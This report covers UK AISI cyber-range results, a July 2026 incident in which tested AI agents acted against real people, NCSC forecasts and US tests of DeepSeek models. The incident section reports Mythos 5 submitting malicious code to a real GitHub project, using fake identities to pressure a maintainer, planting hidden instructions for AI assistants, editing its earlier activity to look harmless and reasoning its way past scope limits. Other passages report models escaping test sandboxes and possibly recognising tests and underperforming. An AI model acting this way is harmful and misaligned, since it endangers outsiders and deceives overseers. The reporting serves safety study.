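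Progress in real runs is less even than this, because models can retry a step and some steps are much harder than others. The April figures suggest this too. If Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs, and three of those runs reached step 32, the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's 16. Comparing only Mythos Preview's weaker runs with all of Opus 4.6's is unfair to Mythos Preview, but the new model seems to have sometimes got past an obstacle that stopped the old one, and otherwise got stuck at around the same point.

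Ten runs is also a small sample. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones six times, and the earlier version finished it three times. UK AISI cites the newer version's stronger results as a reminder that a model can improve between releases, but the results on The Last Ones alone are weak evidence of that. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this big would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence, since the earlier version had not completed that range.

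A partial score also doesn't show why a model stalled. The model may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have the skill but have lost track of a long plan. Similarly, the Cooling Tower result in April didn't show whether Mythos Preview could attack industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and never reached the equipment.

The more serious limitation of both ranges was that they were easy targets. The builders had deliberately planted a chain of weaknesses, so a way through was certain to exist. Nobody was defending the networks, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. It also predicted that ranges without defences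 would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models.

### Zero Energy

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results from a much harder range. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a route through it.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the design in more detail. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, with input from the NCSC. The team followed many standard defensive practices, including threat modelling, and had experts review the design's security. The institute expected the range to stay difficult for some time.

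A model's failure is harder to interpret when the network has no planted route. A model that stops halfway through The Last Ones has fallen short, because the builders know the rest can be done. Zero Energy has no planted route, so nobody could be sure there was a way through until somebody found one. If every model had failed on it, UK AISI could not have told whether the models lacked skill or the network was well defended.

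Models solved the range the first time UK AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, though the institute notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

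The newer Astra model was also cheaper, with a median cost of about $168 per successful attack, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The figures that made the headlines, 5 hours 18 minutes and $50, come from its best run. Thesis9 points out that some reports compared breaking into the network with building it when they said the model had done in five hours what took people five months.

Twelve successes in 12 runs show that the model succeeds most of the time, but not that it always does. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs if the runs were independent.

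The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol shows why the institute needed a harder range. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports nearly equal averages for the two models on that company's own short tests of simulated network attacks, 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra always got through Zero Energy, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

UK AISI seems to have been even more struck by how the Astra models worked than by how often they succeeded. It says that both carried out "original and experimental security research", forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools, where earlier models had mostly applied known techniques. It had not seen this in its ranges before. If the description is right, it matters a good deal for defence, because keeping software up to date protects a company against weaknesses that have already been found and fixed, but does much less against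 an attacker who can find new ones.

A configuration error in the test gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than UK AISI had intended. They still had no login details, but the institute accepts that they effectively started as an attacker who already had a foothold. This has little effect on the comparison with The Last Ones, where models also start inside the network, but it weakens the claim that the models "broke in", since nobody knows how they would have done from outside. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

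### What a range result says about real networks

The results have already contributed to a rating of "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in OpenAI's safety policy. A model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many hardened critical systems in the real world without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a broad goal. According to Thesis9, OpenAI's documentation of 17 November places both GPT-6.2 models at this level, and UK AISI says that Zero Energy supports the rating, mainly on the second condition.

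Irregular came to a more cautious conclusion about GPT-6 Astra, even though the model got through Zero Energy in all 11 attempts. It found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

Both findings can be true if Zero Energy is hardened but not fully hardened. There is no agreed scale for how hardened a network is, and UK AISI itself can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than its earlier ranges. The result is good evidence that the Astra models can put together a new attack from start to finish. It is weaker evidence about "hardened targets", mainly because Zero Energy lacked defenders.

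Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching the network and responding. Even the quickest attack took more than five hours, during which a competent team might have noticed it and disconnected a machine. The test could not measure whether a model would go undetected, keep its access once people started looking for it, or do real damage.

Irregular's figures give a reason to think this gap is important. Besides network attacks, the company scores models on evasion, meaning how well they avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra, which solved Zero Energy every time, scored 52% on evasion, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved it, scored 51%. Their success rates might well have been much closer on a defended range.

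Defences do not necessarily stop these models. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of public ranges from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, includes defensive software on the machines under attack. The lab reported that leading AI systems completed a "non-trivial fraction" of its tasks, and that some altered their attacks to get past the defences. It published these results in June, before either Astra model was available. But security software is still an easier opponent than people who can investigate an alarm and change their plans.

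The effect of size is harder to judge. Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users. A smaller network offers fewer ways in, but it also gives an attacker less to search. A large company usually has old, forgotten machines and staff who click on malicious links. For many businesses, a range that follows standard practice and has passed an expert review is probably a harder target than their own network, at least until somebody notices the attack.

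The perfect scores are also easy to overinterpret, because all 12 runs on Zero Energy attacked the same network. They give a good estimate of how often GPT-6.2 Astra can get through that network, but a poor estimate of how often it would get through a different one built to the same standard. To estimate that, UK AISI would need several such networks, each of which takes months to build.

A familiar worry about published tests is that a model may have read about them in training. This could be a problem for The Last Ones, which UK AISI has described in a public paper. It can hardly explain Zero Energy, since models solved it on first use, and the testers kept internet access off throughout. (Access had been on in July 2026, when agents in another of the institute's tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, as UK AISI's *Incident Report* discloses.)

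In April, it was reasonable to object that the test budgets were generous. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, worked through the costs of the Mythos Preview tests and concluded that a human expert would do the same job more cheaply, quickly and reliably. (Companies pay pen testers, or penetration testers, to attack their networks and report the weaknesses.) Unreliability was a large part of the problem, because a model that finishes three runs in ten needs more than three runs, on average, for each success.

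The objection is weaker now. A full run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, which almost any criminal could afford. On Zero Energy, a typical successful attempt with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, and no attempts failed. The same money might pay for an hour or two of an experienced consultant's time. Bowley compared the model with a person attacking a weaker network, and the model now looks cheaper even on a stronger one.

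The best evidence that these skills carry over to real systems comes from a test that the AI Security Institute reported in July 2026. The institute used leading models to look for configuration mistakes in its own cloud-based research platform. One model found a five-step way for an ordinary user to reach other users' work and data, using less than £150 of tokens. The institute's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The test shows that models can chain steps together outside networks built for testing. It doesn't show whether they could do so against active defenders, because it covered a single platform, with the owner's permission and nobody trying to stop it.

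UK AISI says readers should treat the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Two models have passed the hardest test available, so it can't measure how much more they could do. Failures may also understate a model's ability. GPT-5.6 Sol might have done better with different prompting, and UK AISI had found in the spring that performance on The Last Ones was still improving when models reached the 100-million-token limit. A model could also, in principle, recognise a test and deliberately underperform. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its sealed test environments had identified the institute by name, despite measures to prevent it. That doesn't show that any model has deliberately failed a range, but it is another reason to give successes more weight than failures when judging a model's ability.

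The largest difference between the test and ordinary use is that UK AISI had the models' cyber safeguards switched off. It warns that its findings are no guide to the publicly deployed versions, which have those safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also says it applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Only approved security users are supposed to get the more permissive version of GPT-6.2.

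The 91.5% figure doesn't measure how likely an attack on a whole network is to succeed. About one request in 12 got through, which is a lot for an attacker who can keep trying. But an attack like the one on Zero Energy requires the model to cooperate for hours, and OpenAI may close the account in the meantime. Some caution about safeguards is still warranted, because in February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique for producing jailbreaks that work against even the best-defended systems.

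Safeguards also delay misuse for only a limited time. In July UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, were four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking. The institute did not predict that open-weight models would match the latest gains with the same delay. If they do, ordinary criminals will be able to use roughly the capabilities measured in tests with safeguards off. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

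## A UK cyber test in which AI agents acted against real people

UK AISI switches off models' cyber safeguards when it tests how well they can hack, and until July 2026 it also normally gave them open internet access. Between 25 and 28 July, some of the agents it was testing used that access, without being told to, to target people who had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI said it had never before seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

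### What the agents did

In a routine exercise to compare a new cyber range with an existing one, testers ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in all. They asked each agent to solve a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. They gave the agents internet access because a capable human attacker would have it and because the agents needed to download tools.

In ten of the runs, an agent went beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations online. The institute counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35.

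The nine Mythos 5 runs weren't nine independent decisions. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. But another Mythos agent, quoted in Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, came across such a set-up and worked out how to disrupt it.

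In the most serious run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means putting malicious code into software that other people rely on. It chose a real open-source project on GitHub, where programmers share code and propose changes to each other's work. It researched the project's maintainers, submitted a change containing malicious code, and created several fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. It also sent messages and files to real people, some of them harmful, and planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants to pick up. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

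The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in a sealed environment, where it could do no damage. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance.

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving one of its testing systems. The evaluation team began reading the agent's records within minutes and soon found the malicious change. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. They later worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute also scanned about 40,000 records of older tests for similar behaviour it might have missed.

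An hour is quick, but the activity had started three days earlier. The alert came from general network monitoring because nobody had built a system to watch the evaluation itself. The institute describes the deception as precisely the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover, which is a little generous, since it learned of the deception through that alert, during a test meant to measure hacking ability.

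### Why it happened

According to the institute, the agents did these things to finish the task. The task was hard, and in some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to treat going outside the intended scope as the only way to succeed. This can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026).

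The testers hadn't told the agents to avoid real people or to limit their use of the internet. The institute says it hadn't been clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models, and admits it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Few organisations were better placed than the institute to see the need to revisit it, because it had been measuring how fast models' hacking skills were growing.

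In August the institute could not say whether Mythos 5 had understood that it was acting against real people. During the test the model had called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had good reason to believe they were fictional, the main fault lay in how the testers had set up the exercise. Otherwise, the model had a problem that might well appear elsewhere.

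### Replaying the attack

On 23 October, UK AISI (2026) summarised its attempt to find out in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The full study is *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

An agent on a long task periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from it. The researchers took the record of the July attack, stopped it just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and generated the usual summary. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones and added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person, unconnected with the test, and that the agent was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. An AI tool with no internet access simulated the responses to its actions, so nothing reached the outside world.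 They ran this 25 times at each of nine levels of added information, or 225 times per model. Separately, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. This made no difference to what it did. Even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. (The researchers counted preparing a harmful action as continuing, as well as attempting one.)

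They then added a section to the summary saying "DO NOT ATTACK". Mythos 5 still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs, which has understandably alarmed people. The instruction stopped it in the other 22, whereas information about the victim had not stopped it in any run. A plain prohibition would therefore probably have prevented much of what happened in July, especially if the testers had put it in the task itself, where a model's limits are usually stated. Relying on it would still have been unwise, because with only 25 runs the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

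The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often bad. Most often, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Mythos 5 also reasoned that the challenge must be solvable, so its designers must control the maintainer. This assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. Sometimes the model took the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial.

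Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of invalid argument, and every one favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they questioned, including less capable ones from Anthropic. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them complete a task. However, they knew the maintainer was real, so they may have been more likely to overlook bad arguments for that conclusion. They also had no access to details of the training, and accept that their evidence about causes is indirect.

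### Whether newer models behave better

In the replay, six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in conditions where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. The exception was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But all seven were continuing an attack that Mythos 5 had begun, and a model may be more likely to continue a bad plan than to come up with one.

A second experiment tested whether models would start an attack themselves. The researchers created 100 simulated hacking challenges, each beginning with an account of failed attempts, and recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test.

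| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
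| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Every scenario started with the model stuck, so the 60% does not estimate how often Mythos 5 would attack strangers in ordinary use, or even in ordinary tests. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but mostly because it saw practical obstacles, so it might attack an easier target, and a more capable successor might attack too. The score for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, since it ran out of room to work in 153 of its 200 runs.

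The improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 is hard to interpret because the newer Anthropic models also suspected far more often that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from better guesses about the test. The replay gives some reason for caution, because Mythos 5.1 often continued an attack it was handed, although it almost never launched one in the 100 scenarios.

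Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day as the institute's study. The company agrees with the institute on the basic facts, including the nine runs that affected real people and organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the institute found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether its successors improved because of training or because they were aware of being tested.

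Anthropic knows more about the training, and it also has more to gain from the flattering answer. The institute has declined to choose between the answers, which seems right on the evidence so far. It has given the records to METR, a research non-profit, for independent review.

### The tester as a source of risk

A threat assessment normally starts with an actor who means harm, but in July nobody did. Mythos 5 had the capability, and the institute gave it the opportunity. The nearest thing to intent was the model's persistence in finishing its task. AISI concluded that harm may come from capable agents with privileged access in research settings, as well as from people who misuse public models.

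Assessors therefore have to consider laboratories and testing bodies, where models are most likely to run without safeguards, as places where attacks could begin. The institute stressed that nobody can buy the models in the configuration it tested. That is only partly reassuring, because iTnews reports that the customers Anthropic invites to use Mythos 5 for cyber defence get it without the filters built into the related public model, Fable 5.

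Similar incidents occurred in other organisations' tests. According to Anthropic, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs, and by September it was reporting four incidents in which Claude models had reached the open internet after being told they were in a simulation with no internet access. Järviniemi and colleagues cite further cases involving models from Meta and Google. In October, agents in a test involving the company Trajectory Labs probed a research group's website and impersonated its staff, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

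Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes its own first three incidents, where internet access was a mistake, from the British one, where it was deliberate. Obsolete finds the British case less worrying in some ways, partly because the access was deliberate and the institute responded faster. No agent escaped or attacked the institute's own systems, but deliberate access also means that a public body accepted a risk on behalf of strangers who knew nothing about it.

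### Testing with less of the internet

The institute paused its most dangerous cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute could resume most of its evaluation work, after several teams had worked on security in the intervening weeks with support from the NCSC. The institute said it had made the three changes it promised in August. It controls internet access more tightly, and staff must now justify access instead of granting it by default. It monitors tests as they run so that it can flag or block actions that go too far. It has also reconsidered how it designs tests, on the principle that containment shouldn't depend on a model staying within its limits voluntarily.

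These changes make the tests less realistic, because real attackers look things up and download tools. A model that fails without internet access may have lacked a tool rather than the skill to use it. The institute responds by controlling access finely enough to keep the realism a test needs. So far, the loss of realism seems acceptable when measuring the strongest models, since both Astra models solved the Zero Energy range with internet access off.

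The loss is greater for studying how models behave. A fully simulated test is safe, but a model may recognise that it is simulated. In the 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, partly because models sometimes say so in real use. OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic. This advice is good, but it doesn't help testers interpret good behaviour in a test.

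Anthropic concluded that, in one of its incidents, its monitor, which reviews records after the event, would probably not have flagged what Mythos 5 did, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look legitimate. The new monitoring could make the same mistake during a test if it relies on the model's own account, so the limits on internet access have to work even when the monitoring fails.

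## How the UK's cyber agency forecasts the threat from AI

The NCSC, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, tries to forecast who will attack Britain, why and how soon. Tests on a cyber range can't show this, because they only measure what an AI model can do once somebody has pointed it at a network. The NCSC's analysts collect whatever evidence they can get, including secret intelligence, and state how likely they think each development is. The agency published assessments of AI in January 2024 and May 2025, and another, looking ahead to 2028, in autumn 2026.

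### From evidence to a judgement

NCSC's newest assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, draws on classified intelligence, industry, academic work and open sources, the same mix as in 2025. Analysts condense this evidence into a handful of "key judgements", most of which include a development, a date and a probability. They also state some assumptions. In 2024 they assumed that no breakthrough in "transformative AI" would occur within two years, and warned that one could change their assessment.

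The NCSC's 2024 assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, covers attackers who use AI and expressly excludes attacks on AI tools. Its May 2025 assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, covers both. The agency judged that building AI into the UK's technology almost certainly gives attackers more to aim at, and noted that techniques such as agent hijacking can already give them a way into other systems.

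In 2024 the agency's analysts rated how much AI would help three groups of attackers at each stage of an attack over the next two years. The stages include lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to the next inside a network, and exfiltration, which means taking data out.

| | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms selling to states, organised crime | Novice criminals, hackers-for-hire, hacktivists |
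|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | High | High | Opportunistic |
| Reconnaissance | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Phishing, other deception, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and other tools | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Lateral movement | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
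| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

Splitting attackers up like this is a strength, because a single rating for "the threat" would hide that AI helps a novice write a convincing email far more than it helps a spy agency do so. But the scale is awkward. "Uplift" on its own ranks above "moderate uplift", none of the grades has a number attached, and the entry for states' malware is a probability instead of a grade. The ratings are also only estimates, because nobody ran a trial to measure uplift.

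### The probability yardstick

British intelligence analysts use a shared vocabulary for probability, which the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) maintains. The NCSC applies it to every assessment, judgement or prediction its analysts make.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
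| Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

Some of these phrases mean something different in ordinary English. A manager who reads that an attack is a "realistic possibility" may think the risk is small but serious, when the analysts mean that the chance is close to even. Events they call "unlikely" should happen about three times in ten. The ranges also have gaps between them, so an analyst who thinks the chance is 38% has to decide which way to round.

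### The 2025 forecasts against events

The May 2025 forecasts run to 2027, so some cannot be judged yet, but enough has happened to check several.

One of the agency's clear successes was its forecast of who would gain access to AI hacking tools. The analysts thought it highly likely that these tools would spread to a wider range of states and other groups. They expected skilled criminals to get around the safeguards on commercial models, repurpose AI tools for penetration testing, and sell the results as a service. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency described something very close to this in November 2026. Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks by people combining red-teaming software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly behind an incident involving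 the European Commission.

The same report supports the forecast that AI would highly likely improve existing methods of attack rather than create new ones. According to the agency, none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited was new. The analysts also considered it highly likely that AI would help skilled attackers find and exploit unknown flaws, or "zero-days". That forecast has held up too, as Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"* reports that Google has since disrupted the first campaign to use a zero-day exploit developed with AI.

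The forecast about the number of attacks has been less accurate. In 2025 the analysts said AI would "almost certainly" increase the frequency and intensity of cyber threats. According to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, that year's annual review counted 429 incidents, of which 204 were "nationally significant". The next review, for the year to August 2026, counted 337 incidents that needed the agency's support, of which 80 were nationally significant (Constantin 2026, *NCSC annual review*).

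These figures don't refute the forecast, because they include attacks made without AI and leave out any that victims didn't report. The share of incidents rated nationally significant also halved, from 48% to 24%. This is odd because the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had called the number of incidents "fairly steady" in the spring, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances*. A change in how the agency grades incidents could explain some of the fall. But a forecast made with at least 95% confidence should be easier to see in the agency's own figures.

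Reports since then suggest that the increase came later than forecast. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. Officials still saw no such rise in exploitation at the start of November. Three weeks later the agency reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements can be true if AI-assisted attacks are still a small share of the total, or if attackers mostly use AI to do what they would otherwise have done by hand.

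Automation came sooner than the analysts expected. They thought advanced attacks automated from start to finish were "unlikely" by 2027, and added that skilled people would "need to remain in the loop". Nineteen months later, two models had got through UK AISI's Zero Energy range without human help, so the second statement was wrong as a claim about what AI can do.

The forecast may still be right about what attackers do. The attackers in the November reports used ready-made tools against familiar weaknesses, which most people wouldn't call advanced. During the summer's security tests, AI models reached real systems without anybody directing them to, but mostly by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. Events with a 25–35% chance also happen fairly often, so one surprise doesn't prove the forecasting was bad. The flat statement about skilled people is harder to excuse, because the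 analysts attached no probability to it.

At least one of the key judgements is impossible to score. The analysts saw a realistic possibility (40–50%) that critical systems would become "more vulnerable to advanced threat actors by 2027" if defences lagged or did not change. They didn't specify how to measure vulnerability or how much of a lag would count. Even with a clear measure, a 40–50% forecast is about equally compatible with either outcome.

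The analysts also said that attackers already exploited newly disclosed flaws within days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten this time further. New Zealand's NCSC, the British agency's counterpart, agrees that AI is reducing the time defenders have to patch. The forecast could be checked if somebody published figures for the time between disclosure and exploitation in 2025 and 2026.

### Out-of-date risk assessments

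On 1 December 2026, the day UK AISI published the Zero Energy results, NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, in which Peter Haigh warns that the "unrelenting progress" of the most advanced models changes the risk calculation for all organisations. According to KBY Technologies' account of the warning, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, organisations may need to look again at risks they had accepted as manageable, and a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now probably out of date. That would include NCSC's own assessment of May 2025.

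The December warning also draws on a test of AI models, which neither the 2024 nor the 2025 assessment does. The agency had helped to design the test, and used the result to judge the risk to real networks. It cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed standard for basic security, or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. It expected such attacks to be detectable, though companies would have to monitor their networks to notice them.

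UK AISI can't take this step from a range to real companies by itself, because its testers don't know how well most companies are defended. The NCSC has a much better idea because it handles the incidents. By its figures, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: exploiting a public-facing application, exploiting a remote service, phishing, or misusing a valid account. This is evidence about opportunity, and it suggests that many networks are easier to get into than Zero Energy.

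"Possible – perhaps likely" isn't on the yardstick. It could mean anything from about 40% to 75%, and "a proportion" of networks could mean one in fifty or one in two. A blog post doesn't have to meet the standards of a formal assessment, but many more people will probably act on this post than will read the assessment.

UK AISI's work suggests that open-weight models are four to six months behind the leading ones, so the agency expects comparable hacking ability to reach open models, probably during 2027. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and adding four to six months gives March to May 2027. The agency's wording allows for a longer delay, which is sensible because the lag could change. Based on this timetable, it advises organisations to take whatever they can off the internet and patch the rest within hours instead of days.

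The agency has also become more pessimistic about whether AI will help defenders as much as attackers. In 2024 its analysts wrote that defensive uses of AI would offset the threat, though they couldn't say by how much. In 2025 they saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for defence by 2027, and predicted a divide between systems that keep up and a larger number that don't. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces a more hopeful joint article with the agency, and explains how AI could help harden systems, detect intruders and automate the response. But in September 2026 Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argued that attacks would probably grow because defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

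### Secret evidence and safe forecasts

This method is most useful for assessing intent. The NCSC's 2026 annual review names China as the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure, and says it is highly likely that China intends to do so. Tests of AI models could not support that judgement. They also could not have revealed that Russia's security service, the FSB, would attack Poland's energy grid in December 2025, as the UK and the EU say it did. If the attack had worked, up to half a million people might have lost power.

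The drawback is that outsiders can't check the evidence, because the public got the conclusions of the May 2025 report without the intelligence behind them. Pat McFadden, the minister who presented the report, called it a declassified intelligence assessment, according to Tech Monitor. Readers can't tell whether a given "almost certainly" is based on intercepted messages or a security company's blog post. By contrast, anyone can read the success rates in Zero Energy and argue about what they mean.

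Many of the forecasts are also very unlikely to be wrong. The six key judgements of May 2025 give probabilities for seven statements, and five of these are "almost certain". One of the five is that AI will "continue to make elements of cyber intrusion operations more effective and efficient", which could hardly have turned out false. An agency can build an excellent record with such forecasts while telling readers little. The forecast about full automation was riskier and more useful, even though later events have counted against it.

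Some of the newer forecasts are easier to score. According to Constantin, the 2026 review rates it highly likely that ransomware attackers will have used AI-powered malware against the UK's critical infrastructure by 2028. That forecast has a specific event and a deadline, though people may argue over how much AI makes malware "AI-powered". The forecast that China, Russia and other states will "routinely" use AI in cyber operations by then will be harder to score.

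Even a precise forecast can be hard to judge if people act on it. If companies patch their systems because the agency warned them, fewer attacks will succeed and the warning may look exaggerated. The agency also has a reason to lean towards alarm, since its job is to get organisations to improve their security. It would also take more blame for missing a wave of attacks than for predicting one that never came. Its warnings may still be right, but this is a reason to check them against figures from another source.

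Other governments' public assessments are no easier to test. The US intelligence community's 2025 Annual Threat Assessment treats AI largely as a contest between states, and judges that China almost certainly has a national strategy to displace the US as the most influential AI power by 2030. This is a claim about intent, so it could be true even if the strategy failed. A hospital or an energy company can't use it to work out which attackers AI will help, or at what stage of an attack, which the UK's 2024 table was meant to show.

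On 22 June 2026, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, those of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a warning that Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) describes as a rare joint statement. The warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*, predicts that advanced models will fundamentally transform attack and defence, and adds, "The timeline is not years, it is months." This wording is much blunter than any term on the yardstick, and the agencies gave no probability with it. The NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks five months later, which fits the predicted timing, but it is unclear whether the rise amounts to a fundamental transformation.

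## US tests of Chinese AI models

While the NCSC treats China as a state that may use AI to attack others, CAISI has examined the risk that people outside China will come to depend on Chinese AI models. On 30 September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of American models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model had spread quickly since January. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so any business can download one and build products on it.

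The evaluation had a political mandate, since President Trump's AI Action Plan told CAISI to test leading Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, calling it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". In April, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) had already called DeepSeek a "profound threat to our nation's security". The committee alleged that the company's app sends data to China, that its model censors and manipulates information as Chinese law requires, and that DeepSeek appeared to have built the model with stolen American technology.

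Testing a model can check only some of the committee's complaints. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models itself instead of using the company's online service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. So the results don't show what the app does with people's data, which was the committee's first complaint.

### What CAISI compared

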